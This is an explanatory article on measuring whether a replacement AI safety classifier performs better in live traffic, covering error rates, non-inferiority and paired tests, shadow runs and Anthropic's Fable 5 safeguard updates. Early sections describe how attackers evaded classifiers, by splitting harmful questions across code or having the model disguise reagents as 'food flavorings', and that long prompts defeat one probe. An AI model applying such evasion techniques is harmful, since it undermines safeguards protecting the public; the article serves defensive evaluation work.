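# Measuring whether a new safety classifier is better once it is in production

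## What a safety classifier does and why live comparison is hard

A safety classifier automatically scores requests to an AI service, or the service's replies, for harm. A high enough score triggers a block, a reroute to a different model, or a review. AI companies aim many of these classifiers at a few dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and replace a classifier when it blocks too many ordinary users or when someone finds a way around it. Whoever approves the replacement has to decide whether it is better than the classifier already in use. Tests before release leave much of that question open, so the rest of the evidence has to come from live traffic, where harmful conversations are very rare and nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

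### Where the classifier sits

One simple design uses one classifier to check the request and another to check the reply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used this design for an earlier generation of its "Constitutional Classifiers", which learn from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past it. Some scattered pieces of a harmful question through a file of code so that the request looked harmless. Others told the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", which fooled the classifier that checked only the reply.

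Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which scores the request, then scores the reply in batches as the model writes it, always together with the request. Hired attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older design in 695,000 attempts, and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000. That is about half the rate, but two vulnerabilities are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. The "request" can also include more than what the user typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks cover memory, web search results, files and content from connected apps, so text that the user never wrote can trigger a classifier.

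Running a large classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so some services first screen the traffic with a classifier that needs less and pass only doubtful cases to a larger one. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the first classifier is a probe, a very small classifier that works on the numbers the language model has already computed while processing the text. In a month-long trial on live traffic from December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries. Only the second figure is a flag rate, the share of all conversations on which a classifier acts or would act.

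### Thresholds and what follows a flag

A classifier outputs a numerical score, and the service acts when the score is above a cut-off called the threshold. A common way to choose the threshold is to score a collection of harmless prompts and pick the value that only a fixed share of them exceed. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a target of 1%, ten prompts would score above the threshold. When a classifier scores text as it appears, a single high score can be enough to trigger action. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) scores each token (a word fragment that a language model reads or writes) and raises an alert at the first one above the threshold.

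Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless users, so where to set it is a policy choice. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for Google DeepMind's cyberattack classifiers by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless questions about security. A team using different weights could choose a different classifier from the same scores.

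A small change in a classifier's threshold can greatly change how many attacks it catches. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving answers it would otherwise refuse. One detector caught 11% of a certain family of jailbreaks at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of them at a threshold that flagged 7.6%. The result of a live comparison therefore applies only to the two classifiers at the thresholds used. If someone adjusts either threshold partway through, the earlier data no longer describe that classifier as it now runs.

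A flag can affect the user in several ways. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes refusals that arrive before the model has written anything and refusals that cut a reply off midway. A developer can also have the service rerun the request on another model, often a less capable one. For about an hour after such a fallback, the service sends later requests in that conversation straight to the substitute model. One flag can therefore affect many requests, which is a good reason to count conversations instead of requests.

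OpenAI holds some replies back while it runs a further automated check. After repeated risky requests, an account may have every request checked this way for a while, though OpenAI tells users that a notice about these checks does not by itself mean they broke the rules. Flags can also prompt human review. OpenAI (2025) combines human review with classifiers to find child sexual abuse material.

### The four outcomes, on an invented service

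A conversation is either harmful or harmless, and a classifier either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Two are errors, a false positive, which is a harmless conversation that the classifier flags, and a miss, which is a harmful conversation that it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of conversations that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful.

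The examples from here on use figures for an invented AI service. It handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, so prevalence is 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The old classifier flags 40,000 conversations a day and catches 80 of the harmful ones. The new classifier flags 10,000 and catches 90.

| Per day | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 80 | 90 |
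| Harmful, not flagged (misses) | 20 | 10 |
| Harmless but flagged (false positives) | 39,920 | 9,910 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 9,959,980 | 9,989,990 |
| Flag rate | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| False-positive rate (share of harmless conversations flagged) | 0.399% | 0.099% |
| Recall | 80% | 90% |
| Precision | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The new classifier is better on every line of the table, but the service's staff don't have this table. They know only the total number of conversations and the number of flags, so they must estimate everything that depends on knowing which conversations are harmful.

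Harm this rare is realistic. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and said such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare. Harm on the invented service is ten times rarer than that, if we ignore the difference between messages and conversations.

Precision is very low for both classifiers, at 0.2% and 0.9%. Since nearly every flag is a false positive, the flag rate is almost the same as the false-positive rate. The two can never differ by more than the prevalence, here a thousandth of a percentage point, and the flag rate can be measured without labels. The service handles about 7,000 conversations a minute, so ten minutes of full traffic produce roughly 280 flags from the old classifier and 70 from the new one. Chance typically moves those counts by about 17 and 8,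 so ten minutes is enough to show that the new classifier flags about a quarter as many harmless users.

Companies publish the share of all queries refused as if it were the refusal rate on harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the share of queries refused, while Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the same figure as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The two rates are nearly equal as long as harmful queries are much rarer than one in 2,000. If harmful queries made up 0.01% of traffic, up to a fifth of the refusals could be correct.

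The old classifier misses 20 harmful conversations among the 9,960,000 it does not flag, and the new one misses 10 among 9,990,000. These misses don't show up on a dashboard. If the new classifier caught only 9 harmful conversations a day instead of 90 but still flagged 10,000 conversations in total, the flag rate would remain 0.1% and the release would look just as successful.

A real replacement shows the same imbalance, with a published figure only for the change that was easier to measure. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained Claude Fable 5's biology classifier, which had been sending many everyday health questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. It gives no figure for misses and says only that the company verified the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use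 content (material with both legitimate and dangerous applications). The company may well have had better evidence than it published.

### Few events and few labels

Two separate shortages make misses hard to compare, and it is worth keeping them apart because they call for different remedies.

The first difficulty is that harmful events are rare. If the service had a perfect and free way to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones, and tried the new classifier on a random 1% of traffic for 30 days, the classifier would see about 30 harmful conversations and miss about 3. The old classifier would miss about 6 in a group of the same size. Chance alone commonly shifts counts that small by two or three, so even with perfect labels, the staff could not say with confidence after a month which classifier misses less. More traffic or a longer trial would help, but better labels would not.

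The second difficulty is a shortage of trustworthy labels. Over a month of full traffic, the service has about 3,000 harmful conversations, of which the old classifier misses 600 and the new one would miss 300. Those numbers are large enough for a comparison, but the missed conversations are hard to find. A reviewer who read 200 randomly chosen unflagged conversations a day would find one of the old classifier's misses about once every 2,500 working days, or ten years. Running both classifiers on the same traffic narrows the search, because one classifier's flags can reveal the other's misses, but it doesn't reveal the harmful conversations that both miss.

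A language model can read the conversations much faster than a person, but at this prevalence even a low error rate produces far more false alarms than real misses. If the model wrongly labelled one in a thousand harmless conversations as harmful, then labelling everything the new classifier left unflagged would produce about 9,990 false alarms alongside the 10 real misses. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the false alarms increase in proportion to the misses.

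People do not always agree on the right label either. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards sorts requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. In the "high-risk dual use" category, which includes testing a company's defences by breaking into them, whether a request is legitimate work or an attack depends on who is doing it and under what authorization. A transcript often lacks that information, so even a careful reader may not be able to tell which it is.

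Published labels may also be unreliable. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies that HarmBench, a public benchmark, counted as harmful, only 3 met their stricter standard of actionable harm. Alfano and colleagues exclude doubtful cases. Their labelling model works through a set of policy questions and assigns a label only when every remaining line of reasoning leads to the same answer. This avoids doubtful labels, but it also means that their headline result, 93.1% of harmful passages caught, applies to the clearer cases, while live traffic also includes ambiguous ones.

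### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

A fixed test set avoids both shortages, because its builders can include as many harmful examples as they like and label each one carefully. But a new classifier that beats the old one on such a set may not be better in production.

A threshold tuned on one kind of harmless text behaves differently on another. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds so that detectors would flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection of instructions. On prompts from real chatbot users, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model it guarded. Rates can also fall below the target. Cunningham and colleagues tuned their older system and their exchange classifier to each refuse 0.1% of a public set of chatbot conversations, but on production traffic they refused 0.073% and 0.038%, respectively. That is almost a twofold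 difference, although some of it may come from differences in the traffic each system handled.

Test sets are also small compared with live traffic. Anthropic built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and tested it on hundreds of synthetic prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones with no false positives. Once in use, it flagged harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. A test that small can show no false positives by chance. The old classifier on the invented service flags 40,000 conversations a day, yet it would produce no false positives in about 30% of tests using 300 typical harmless prompts.

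Recall also varies with the traffic a classifier sees. One simple probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 14% of short attack prompts and 99% of attacks hidden in very long ones, so its recall in production would depend largely on how attackers format their requests. Many test sets are not designed to match production traffic. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI cautions that it built certain evaluations around cases its models handled badly and that the error rates are not representative of average traffic.

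A probe classifies prompts using the internal numbers of a particular language model, so its performance can also change when a company updates that model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that ordinary updates shifted the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold while AUROC, a standard score for how well a classifier ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, barely moved. Rechecking only AUROC would have missed most of the failures.

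Attackers also change their methods deliberately. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. By June 12 the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past them, and before the end of the month Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% is recall against one method that the company already knew about. No test set from June could measure how the classifier does against methods that people invent after its release.

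## Deciding in advance what "better" means

The new classifier on the invented service does better on every measure, but most replacements make fewer errors of one kind and more of another. Whether such a replacement is better depends on which kind of error matters more and how large an increase in the other is tolerable. People who decide this after seeing the results can usually find a measure, a product or a week in which the classifier they prefer does better.

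The staff should write down how they will judge the new classifier before anyone reads live data. The plan names a primary measure, which the new classifier has to improve, and several guardrail metrics, which must not get worse by more than a stated margin. It also sets the unit for each count, the rule for releasing or stopping, and when the staff will look at the data. The timing is set in advance because, according to Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, applying an ordinary test repeatedly as data arrive makes false alarms more likely.

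A plan for the invented service might look like this, with margins as invented as the service:

| Measure | Unit | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| False positives (primary) | Conversation | Clearly fewer than now |
| Misses | Harmful conversation | Miss rate less than 5 percentage points above the old classifier's |
| Flag rate in each large user group and product | Conversation | Less than a tenth higher |
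| Appeals | Conversation | Less than a tenth more |
| Retries after a block | Conversation | Less than a tenth more |
| Delay for the slowest 1% of replies | Reply | Less than 200 milliseconds longer |
| Computing cost | Conversation | Less than 10% higher |
| Abandonment (users who do not return within a week) | Account | Less than 0.1 percentage points higher |

### What to count

The reason for replacing the old classifier usually determines the primary measure. If users complained about needless blocks, the primary measure would be false positives, with recall as a guardrail. These roles would be reversed if someone had found a way around the old classifier.

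Accuracy, the share of conversations classified correctly, is a bad measure of whether a classifier is better. On the invented service, a classifier that never flagged anything would get about 99.999% of conversations right, compared with about 99.6% for the old classifier. The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) argues that regulators should read the word as precision and recall, because literal accuracy is uninformative when violations are rare.

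A low false-positive rate is not evidence of a low miss rate. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, a model with few false positives let through the statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, apparently because the statement contains no slur. Two models built for moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items, respectively.

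Choosing whether to count messages or users matters as much as choosing the measure. OpenAI estimated that signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the users active in a week, a rate seven times as high. Counting requests also allows the classifier's own blocking to inflate the count, because a blocked user who rephrases four times produces five flagged requests.

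Counting conversations is a sensible default, but it can overstate how well a classifier performs against persistent attackers. Suppose an attacker makes ten independent attempts. With the old classifier's recall of 80%, at least one attempt succeeds 89% of the time. With the new classifier's recall of 90%, the figure is still 65%, even though the miss rate per conversation has halved. Where a single success does the damage, the plan should also count the accounts that got through at least once.

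### Guardrails for ordinary users

Total false positives can fall while one group's rise. Suppose 200,000 of the service's daily conversations are in Portuguese, and the new classifier flags 1,200 of them where the old one flagged 800. Portuguese speakers are worse off, even though total flags drop from 40,000 to 10,000.

False positive rates can differ greatly between subjects. seconds0's *fable5 classifier fpr*, an outside test of Claude Fable 5's classifiers from June 2026, used 15 harmless exam questions from each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions on school biology, 11 on virology, and none on mathematics or computer security. The overall rate was 36% (43 of 120), but almost none of the subjects had a rate close to that. With only 15 questions per subject, a subject with every question blocked could have a true rate of around 80%, but chance doesn't explain the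 gap between 15 blocks and none.

Appeals, retries and abandonment show how blocks affect users, and each should be measured as a share of all conversations rather than of blocked users. Suppose 30% of users blocked by the old classifier try again, compared with 50% of those blocked by the new one. The new classifier looks worse, even though it blocks fewer people and retries have fallen from 12,000 a day to 5,000. The retry rate may have risen because the new classifier stopped blocking people who used to leave without retrying. Retries are still ambiguous, because attackers rephrase as well as honest users, and the number of appeals depends on how easy the appeal form is to find.

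Abandonment by users is slower to appear and probably matters most to the business. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of safety interventions.

Delay and cost can be measured without labels, but the average delay can hide long waits for a few users. If a classifier sends 5% of conversations to a second stage that takes one second, the average wait grows by only 50 milliseconds and the median doesn't change, but one user in twenty waits a second longer. The plan therefore measures delay on the slowest 1% of replies.

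### Showing that misses have not risen

A standard significance test assumes that the two classifiers are equal and looks for evidence of a difference. That assumption is wrong for a guardrail, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a difference even when the new classifier is much worse. *Suitability Filter* (2025) applies a non-inferiority test to deployed classifiers and explains that this test instead assumes the new case is worse by more than the margin until the data show otherwise.

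For misses on the invented service, the two hypotheses are:

- Null hypothesis: new miss rate − old miss rate ≥ 5 percentage points.
- Alternative: new miss rate − old miss rate < 5 percentage points.

The staff estimate the difference and calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that would capture the true difference in 95% of repeated experiments. The new classifier passes if the upper end of the interval is below 5 points. A slightly worse classifier, with an estimate above zero, can therefore pass as long as the data rule out its being worse by 5 points or more.

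The trial in the previous section has 30 harmful conversations for each classifier and perfect labels. The old classifier misses 6 (20%) and the new one misses 3 (10%), a difference of −10 points. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate, is 9.1 points. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is −10 + 1.96 × 9.1, or about +8 points, so the new classifier fails even though it misses half as many conversations. With ten times as much traffic and the same miss rates, the standard error shrinks to 2.9 points and the upper end falls to about −4. The new classifier then passes, and the data also show that it is better.

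Showing that two classifiers are equally good takes far more data. If both had a true miss rate of 20%, the test would need about 1,000 harmful conversations in each arm (each group in a live experiment) to have an 80% chance of passing the new classifier. With all traffic split evenly between the two, collecting them would take 20 days, again assuming perfect labels.

These figures treat every harmful conversation as independent, which overstates the evidence when one attacker produces many of them. A common correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per account and ρ is how similar outcomes are within an account. If 60 accounts each produce five harmful conversations and ρ is 0.5, the 300 conversations provide only as much information as 100 independent ones. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) develops a non-inferiority test for this kind of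 clustered data.

The margin is a judgment about acceptable harm. A five-point margin on this service means tolerating up to five extra missed conversations a day, or 150 a month, and whoever signs the plan should see those numbers. Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples the data needed, to about 4,000 harmful conversations in each arm and 80 days of full traffic. It is tempting to pick whatever margin the available data can support. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of automated decision models, states that its 2-point margin for accuracy is the smallest its paired comparison could show, and advises choosing a smaller one where wrong actions have serious consequences.

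The plan should also state the interval's confidence level. That audit requires the upper end of a 95% interval to fall below the margin, so an unacceptable method has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. *SafeStart* (2026) tests a way of running language models with fewer of their components active, and allows harmful responses to rise by less than 3 points. It uses a 90% interval, so an unacceptable method has up to a 5% chance of passing.

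Losses within the margin can also add up. If the service replaced its classifier four times, and each replacement had just under 5 points less recall than the one before, recall could fall from 80% to about 60% even though every replacement passed its test. A fixed minimum, such as 75% recall, prevents this.

In practice, finding no sign of harm is very different from showing that a model is no worse than the margin allows. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated updates to a model evaluated on 32 slices of data, with 512 examples per slice. They made one slice slightly worse than its tolerance allowed, so the update should not have been released. A rule that blocked the update only if it detected significant harm released it in 99.7% of trials. A rule that only checked whether the estimates fell within tolerance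 released it in about 41%, and a non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%.

That protection can also block real improvements. When Zhang and colleagues ran their procedure on a public dataset of digits, it kept the old model every time, even when the new one was more accurate on average, because there was too little data to certify any new model. The same is likely to happen often in a service with 100 harmful conversations a day.

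### Several guardrails at once

With eight tests in the plan, someone will ask whether to make each one stricter to allow for the number of tests. The answer depends on how the release rule combines them. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, work through the rule that the music service Spotify uses. It recommends release only if:

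- at least one success metric (a measure the change should improve) clearly improves;
- every guardrail passes its non-inferiority test;
- no metric gets significantly worse;
- checks on the experiment itself find nothing wrong, for instance that traffic split in the intended proportions.

If a classifier must pass every guardrail to be released, adding guardrails does not make a bad release more likely, so no correction for multiple testing is needed. A classifier that misses far too much passes the test for misses at most 2.5% of the time, and the other tests cannot raise its chance of release.

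Requiring every guardrail to pass reduces power, the chance that a classifier which deserves to pass does pass. If ten independent guardrails each have 80% power, all ten pass only 0.8¹⁰ of the time, or about 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues fix this by dividing the permitted failure rate among the tests. The plan above has one primary measure and seven guardrails if each row counts as one test, so a target of 80% power overall means 97.5% for each. If the two classifiers are equally good, the test for misses then needs nearly 2,000 harmful conversations in each arm instead of about 1,000, and takes 39 days instead of 20.

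An equal division is wasteful on a service like this one, though. Flag rates and delays come from millions of conversations, so those tests almost never fail by chance. The failure rates must total no more than 20%, so the staff can give nearly all of the 20% to the test for misses.

Each test needs a stricter significance threshold when improvement on any one of several metrics is enough to release the new classifier. Suppose the metrics are false positives, appeals and abandonment, each tested at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, a classifier that has no effect on any of these metrics will still pass at least one test about 14% of the time, so each test should use a third of 5%. Checks for deterioration need the same correction if any one of them can halt the release. Twenty independent checks at 5% each would halt a harmless release 64% of the time.

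Trying several thresholds on the same live data also counts as multiple testing. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the tolerance. Testing each one as if it were the only candidate passed at least one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted error by the number of candidates cut that to 3.0%.

With millions of conversations, an extra delay of 5 milliseconds can be statistically significant but unimportant, and Spotify's third condition would still advise against release. A safety plan should therefore specify whether a statistically significant loss within the margin blocks the release, and what happens when the data are inconclusive. In that case, Zhang and colleagues keep the old model and require new data for another attempt, which stops people from rerunning the analysis until it passes.

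### Why a classifier's own flags cannot measure harm

The easiest way to measure harm is to count what the classifier catches, but that count is misleading when the classifier itself has changed. On the invented service, the new classifier would raise confirmed harmful conversations from 80 a day to 90. A chart of "harmful conversations detected" would show harm rising by an eighth, even though the number that got through fell from 20 to 10. If the new classifier caught only 9, the same chart would show harm almost disappearing.

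The raw number of flags misleads in the other direction. It falls from 40,000 to 10,000, which a reader could mistake for a three-quarters drop in harmful use. Wei and colleagues describe the same confusion in social media companies' reports, where a rise in hate-speech takedowns can mean more hate speech, more enforcement or a change in policy.

A less visible version of the error comes from old labels. If reviewers have only looked at conversations the old classifier flagged, then it caught every known harmful conversation. Its recall on that collection is 100% by construction, so the new classifier can at best match it.

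The remedy is to measure harm the same way whichever classifier is running. The best candidate is prevalence by exposure, which means labeling a sample of what users actually received, whether or not either classifier flagged it. Facebook does this with content that people have seen. The invented service would measure the rate of harmful conversations that got through, which is two per million under the old classifier and one per million under the new. Rates this low make the two classifiers hard to tell apart, as do mistakes by the grader (the person or language model that labels the sample). Exposure to harm also changes for reasons unrelated to the classifier, such as a new jailbreak spreading online, so both classifiers have to run on traffic from the same period.

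User reports take very little effort to collect and can reveal harms that neither classifier is designed to detect. They work tolerably when the user is the victim, as with an abusive reply. Someone who wants help with a weapon will not report getting it, so for the most dangerous subjects a low number of reports is very little evidence that harm is rare. The number of reports also depends on where the report button is.

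The most trustworthy individual labels come from investigators confirming that an account was used for harm. But investigations are slow and few, and many begin with a flag, so their results depend partly on the classifier being measured. If the new classifier gives investigators better leads, they will confirm more abuse in its arm. Outside leads, such as police inquiries or reports from victims, avoid this problem but over-represent the kinds of harm that outsiders can see. A plan could use confirmed cases to check the labelled sample, with investigators giving both arms equal attention.

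### Anthropic's August 2026 biology update

Anthropic's update to Claude Fable 5's biology classifier shows how much a single headline measure can leave out. Anthropic deliberately launched the model in June with almost all biology queries blocked. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average across all subjects. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes users whose harmless requests set off the classifiers and whose sessions sometimes stopped mid-task.

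Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the list of rules that the classifier learns from, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. On August 7, it reported an 85% fall in biology-related fallbacks, based on its own testing across its products. The effect on total fallbacks depends on biology's share of them. If biology caused half of the fallbacks in one product and a tenth in another, their totals would fall by about 43% and 8.5%. The products also handle flags differently. On the API, which developers use to access the model from their own programs, automatic switching is off unless the customer sets it up, so a flag may not produce a fallback.

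The 85% drop in fallbacks is good evidence that far fewer harmless biology questions now go to the weaker model. But it doesn't measure the drop in false positives alone, because fallbacks also include correct flags. That hardly matters on the invented service, where 99.8% of the old classifier's flags are false. It could matter a lot here, because Anthropic still intends to block dual-use work such as virology, toxicology and molecular design, and professional biologists may often ask about those subjects.

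Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 fallbacks at launch were correct, and that 150 fallbacks remain after the update. If the new classifier still catches all 100, false positives have fallen from 900 to 50, or by 94%. If it catches only half, they have fallen from 900 to 100, or by 89%. The headline figure, an 85% drop in total fallbacks, is the same in both cases. If 300 of the original 1,000 were correct, the new classifier must miss at least half of them, because only 150 fallbacks remain. These numbers are hypothetical, but a published estimate of how many launch fallbacks were correct would rule out some of these possibilities. So would rerunning a set of known harmless questions like the one seconds0 used, which measures false positives directly.

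Anthropic's only statement on misses is that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on such content, which could mean 99% recall or 85%. The company published no margin, sample size or comparison with the old classifier. It attributes the improvement to the new classifier being better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, which is plausible given the retraining. But raising the old classifier's threshold could also have cut fallbacks by 85%, while increasing misses, and the published figure would be the same in either case.

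A few weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported recall on harmful cyber examples separately from block rates on defensive work. Axios, covering the same release, reported reductions of 85% for biology and roughly 60% per session for some users' cybersecurity work. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biology safeguards, so the biology figure presumably refers to the August change again, not to a second 85% reduction.

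The separate cyber figures are the right kind of evidence, but they have limits. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the highest possible score on the recall test, so that test could not measure any further improvement. For the vulnerability-finding comparison, Anthropic sampled conversations from traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out, then had a language model grade them. Any attack the probes missed would therefore not be in the sample.

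## Running the old and new classifiers on the same traffic

Classifiers that run in different weeks or on different users score different conversations, so their results can differ even when they are equally good. In a shadow run, both classifiers score the same live conversations, but only the old one acts. The service records what the new one would have done. Since the new classifier can't block anyone by mistake, the staff can run it on all 10 million daily conversations from the start. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers automated controllers for computer networks, recommends a shadow run before any trial in which a new system acts on real users.

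### How a shadow run works

On the invented service, a shadow run would go like this:

1. The service sends each request to the old classifier as usual and a copy to the new one. The copy goes through a separate queue, so a slow or crashed new classifier can't hold up a reply.
2. As the model writes its reply, both classifiers score the same text, along with the same files and search results.
3. The service acts on the old classifier's decision and ignores the new one's.
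4. The service logs both scores, both thresholds, the time, the product, and the versions of the two classifiers and of the model they guard.
5. The staff match the two records for each conversation and count the flags.

The version numbers matter because updating either classifier, or the guarded model, effectively starts a new run. If the staff log scores as well as decisions, they can work out what the new classifier would have flagged at another threshold, though they would need fresh data to test a threshold chosen that way.

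Missing scores can badly distort the comparison. If the new classifier times out on one conversation in a thousand, 10,000 conversations a day have no score, which is as many as it flags. Counting them as "not flagged" would make its flag rate look lower than it is. Very long conversations probably time out most often, and attackers sometimes hide harmful requests in them.

A shadow run covers about half of the plan in the previous section. It measures how much compute the new classifier uses and the flag rate in each user group without any labels. If the new classifier would flag more Portuguese conversations than the old one, the staff find out before it blocks any Portuguese speakers. Measuring false positives and misses requires labels, but far fewer than one might expect.

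### The four cells

Every conversation falls into one of four cells, depending on which classifiers flag it.

| Per day | Conversations | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 6,000 | 75 |
| Only the old classifier flags | 34,000 | 5 |
| Only the new classifier flags | 4,000 | 15 |
| Neither flags | 9,956,000 | 5 |

The log gives the staff the first column of numbers after one day. They have to find the second by labelling.

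The old classifier catches 75 + 5 = 80 harmful conversations and the new one catches 75 + 15 = 90. The difference is:

(75 + 15) − (75 + 5) = 15 − 5 = 10

The 75 cancels out whatever its value, and the harmful conversations that neither classifier flags don't enter the sum. The staff can therefore learn which classifier catches more harmful conversations, and how many more, by labeling only the disagreement set, the conversations that exactly one classifier flags. That is 38,000 conversations a day, less than 0.4% of traffic. The same subtraction works for false positives. The old classifier alone flags 33,995 harmless conversations and the new one alone flags 3,985, so the new classifier produces 30,010 fewer false positives.

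Running both classifiers on the same traffic makes misses much easier to find. Among conversations that only the new classifier flags, one in 267 is harmful, so a reviewer who reads 200 a day would find one of the old classifier's misses every day or two, instead of every ten years. Among conversations that only the old classifier flags, one in 6,800 is harmful, so the same reviewer would find one of the new classifier's misses about every seven working weeks. The staff will probably want to group conversations by which classifiers flagged them and label a sample from each group instead of everything in it.

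All this assumes the labels are correct. The old classifier alone flagged more than eight times as many conversations as the new one alone, so a grader that sometimes labels harmless conversations as harmful will add more false catches to the old classifier's count.

### Could 15 against 5 be chance?

McNemar's test is the standard way to check a paired result like this one. If the two classifiers were equally good at catching harm, each harmful conversation in the disagreement set would be as likely to fall in one cell as in the other, like a coin toss. The test asks how surprising the observed split would then be. With b harmful conversations that only the new classifier flags and c that only the old one flags, the test statistic is:

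z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (15 − 5) / √20 = 2.24

If the classifiers were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2.5% of the time (the p-value). One day of full traffic is therefore enough to get below the usual 5% threshold, if someone finds and correctly labels all 20 conversations.

With counts this small, the version of the test matters. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs each. The formula above sometimes exceeded the intended false alarm rate of 5%, reaching 5.4% at worst. The exact version never exceeded 5%, but was so conservative that it often missed real differences. The mid-p version, a compromise, stayed within 5% in every scenario and detected differences almost as well as the formula.

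For 15 against 5, all three versions of the test give p-values below 5%. For 14 against 5, the formula gives 3.9%, the mid-p version 4.1% and the exact version 6.4%, so the staff could get the verdict they wanted by choosing which version to use. The plan should therefore name the version in advance. Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact version in any situation, so mid-p is a sensible choice here.

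As with the non-inferiority test, the evidence is weaker than it looks if many of the conversations come from one persistent account.

Pairing helps because it removes a large source of noise. Suppose the staff instead split a day's traffic in half and ran one classifier on each half. The old classifier would catch about 40 harmful conversations and the new one about 45. Chance typically moves the difference between these counts by √(40 + 45), or about 9, which is nearly twice the expected difference of 5. In the shadow run, the difference is 10 and chance moves it by only √20, or about 4.5. The split design would need 17 days to give equally strong evidence.

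Most of the noise in the split design comes from harmful conversations that both classifiers would catch. By chance, one half of the traffic gets more of them, which makes its classifier look better. In a shadow run, each of these conversations adds one to both classifiers' totals, so the difference between the totals doesn't change.

Pairing also shortens the non-inferiority test from the previous section. When both classifiers miss 20% of harmful conversations, that test needs about 1,000 harmful conversations in each arm, or 20 days of full traffic. If the classifiers disagree on 20 of every 100 harmful conversations, as they do here, a paired test with the same margin and power needs about 630 in total, which the service receives in just over six days.

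### What still needs the "neither" cell

Calculating recall requires the number of harmful conversations that both classifiers miss. On the invented service that number is 5, so recall is 80% for the old classifier and 90% for the new one. If it were 95, the other three cells would be the same, but recall would be 42% and 47%. The ratio of the two recalls would still be 90 to 80, so the staff can report that the new classifier catches an eighth more harm than the old one without knowing how much harm there is in total.

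Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they give two screening tests to the same people and further examine only those who test positive. Chock, Irwig and colleagues point out in *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* (1997) that this design gives no unbiased estimate of either test's true-positive rate. According to *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2014), researchers need further assumptions to work out the disease rate among people who test negative on both tests.

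*Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology*, a large study, compared tests by the ratio of their true-positive rates. Its planners calculated that they needed about 25,500 women for a 90% chance of detecting a rise in recall from 60% to 80%. At the prevalence and follow-up rate they assumed, a sample of that size would include roughly 150 cases of disease. The invented service receives about that many harmful conversations in a day and a half.

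The study also reported absolute recall, because women who tested negative on three different tests almost certainly didn't have the disease. It is much less safe to assume that a request is harmless because both classifiers passed it. Attackers reword their requests until one gets through, and two classifiers trained from the same written rules may well miss the same harmful requests.

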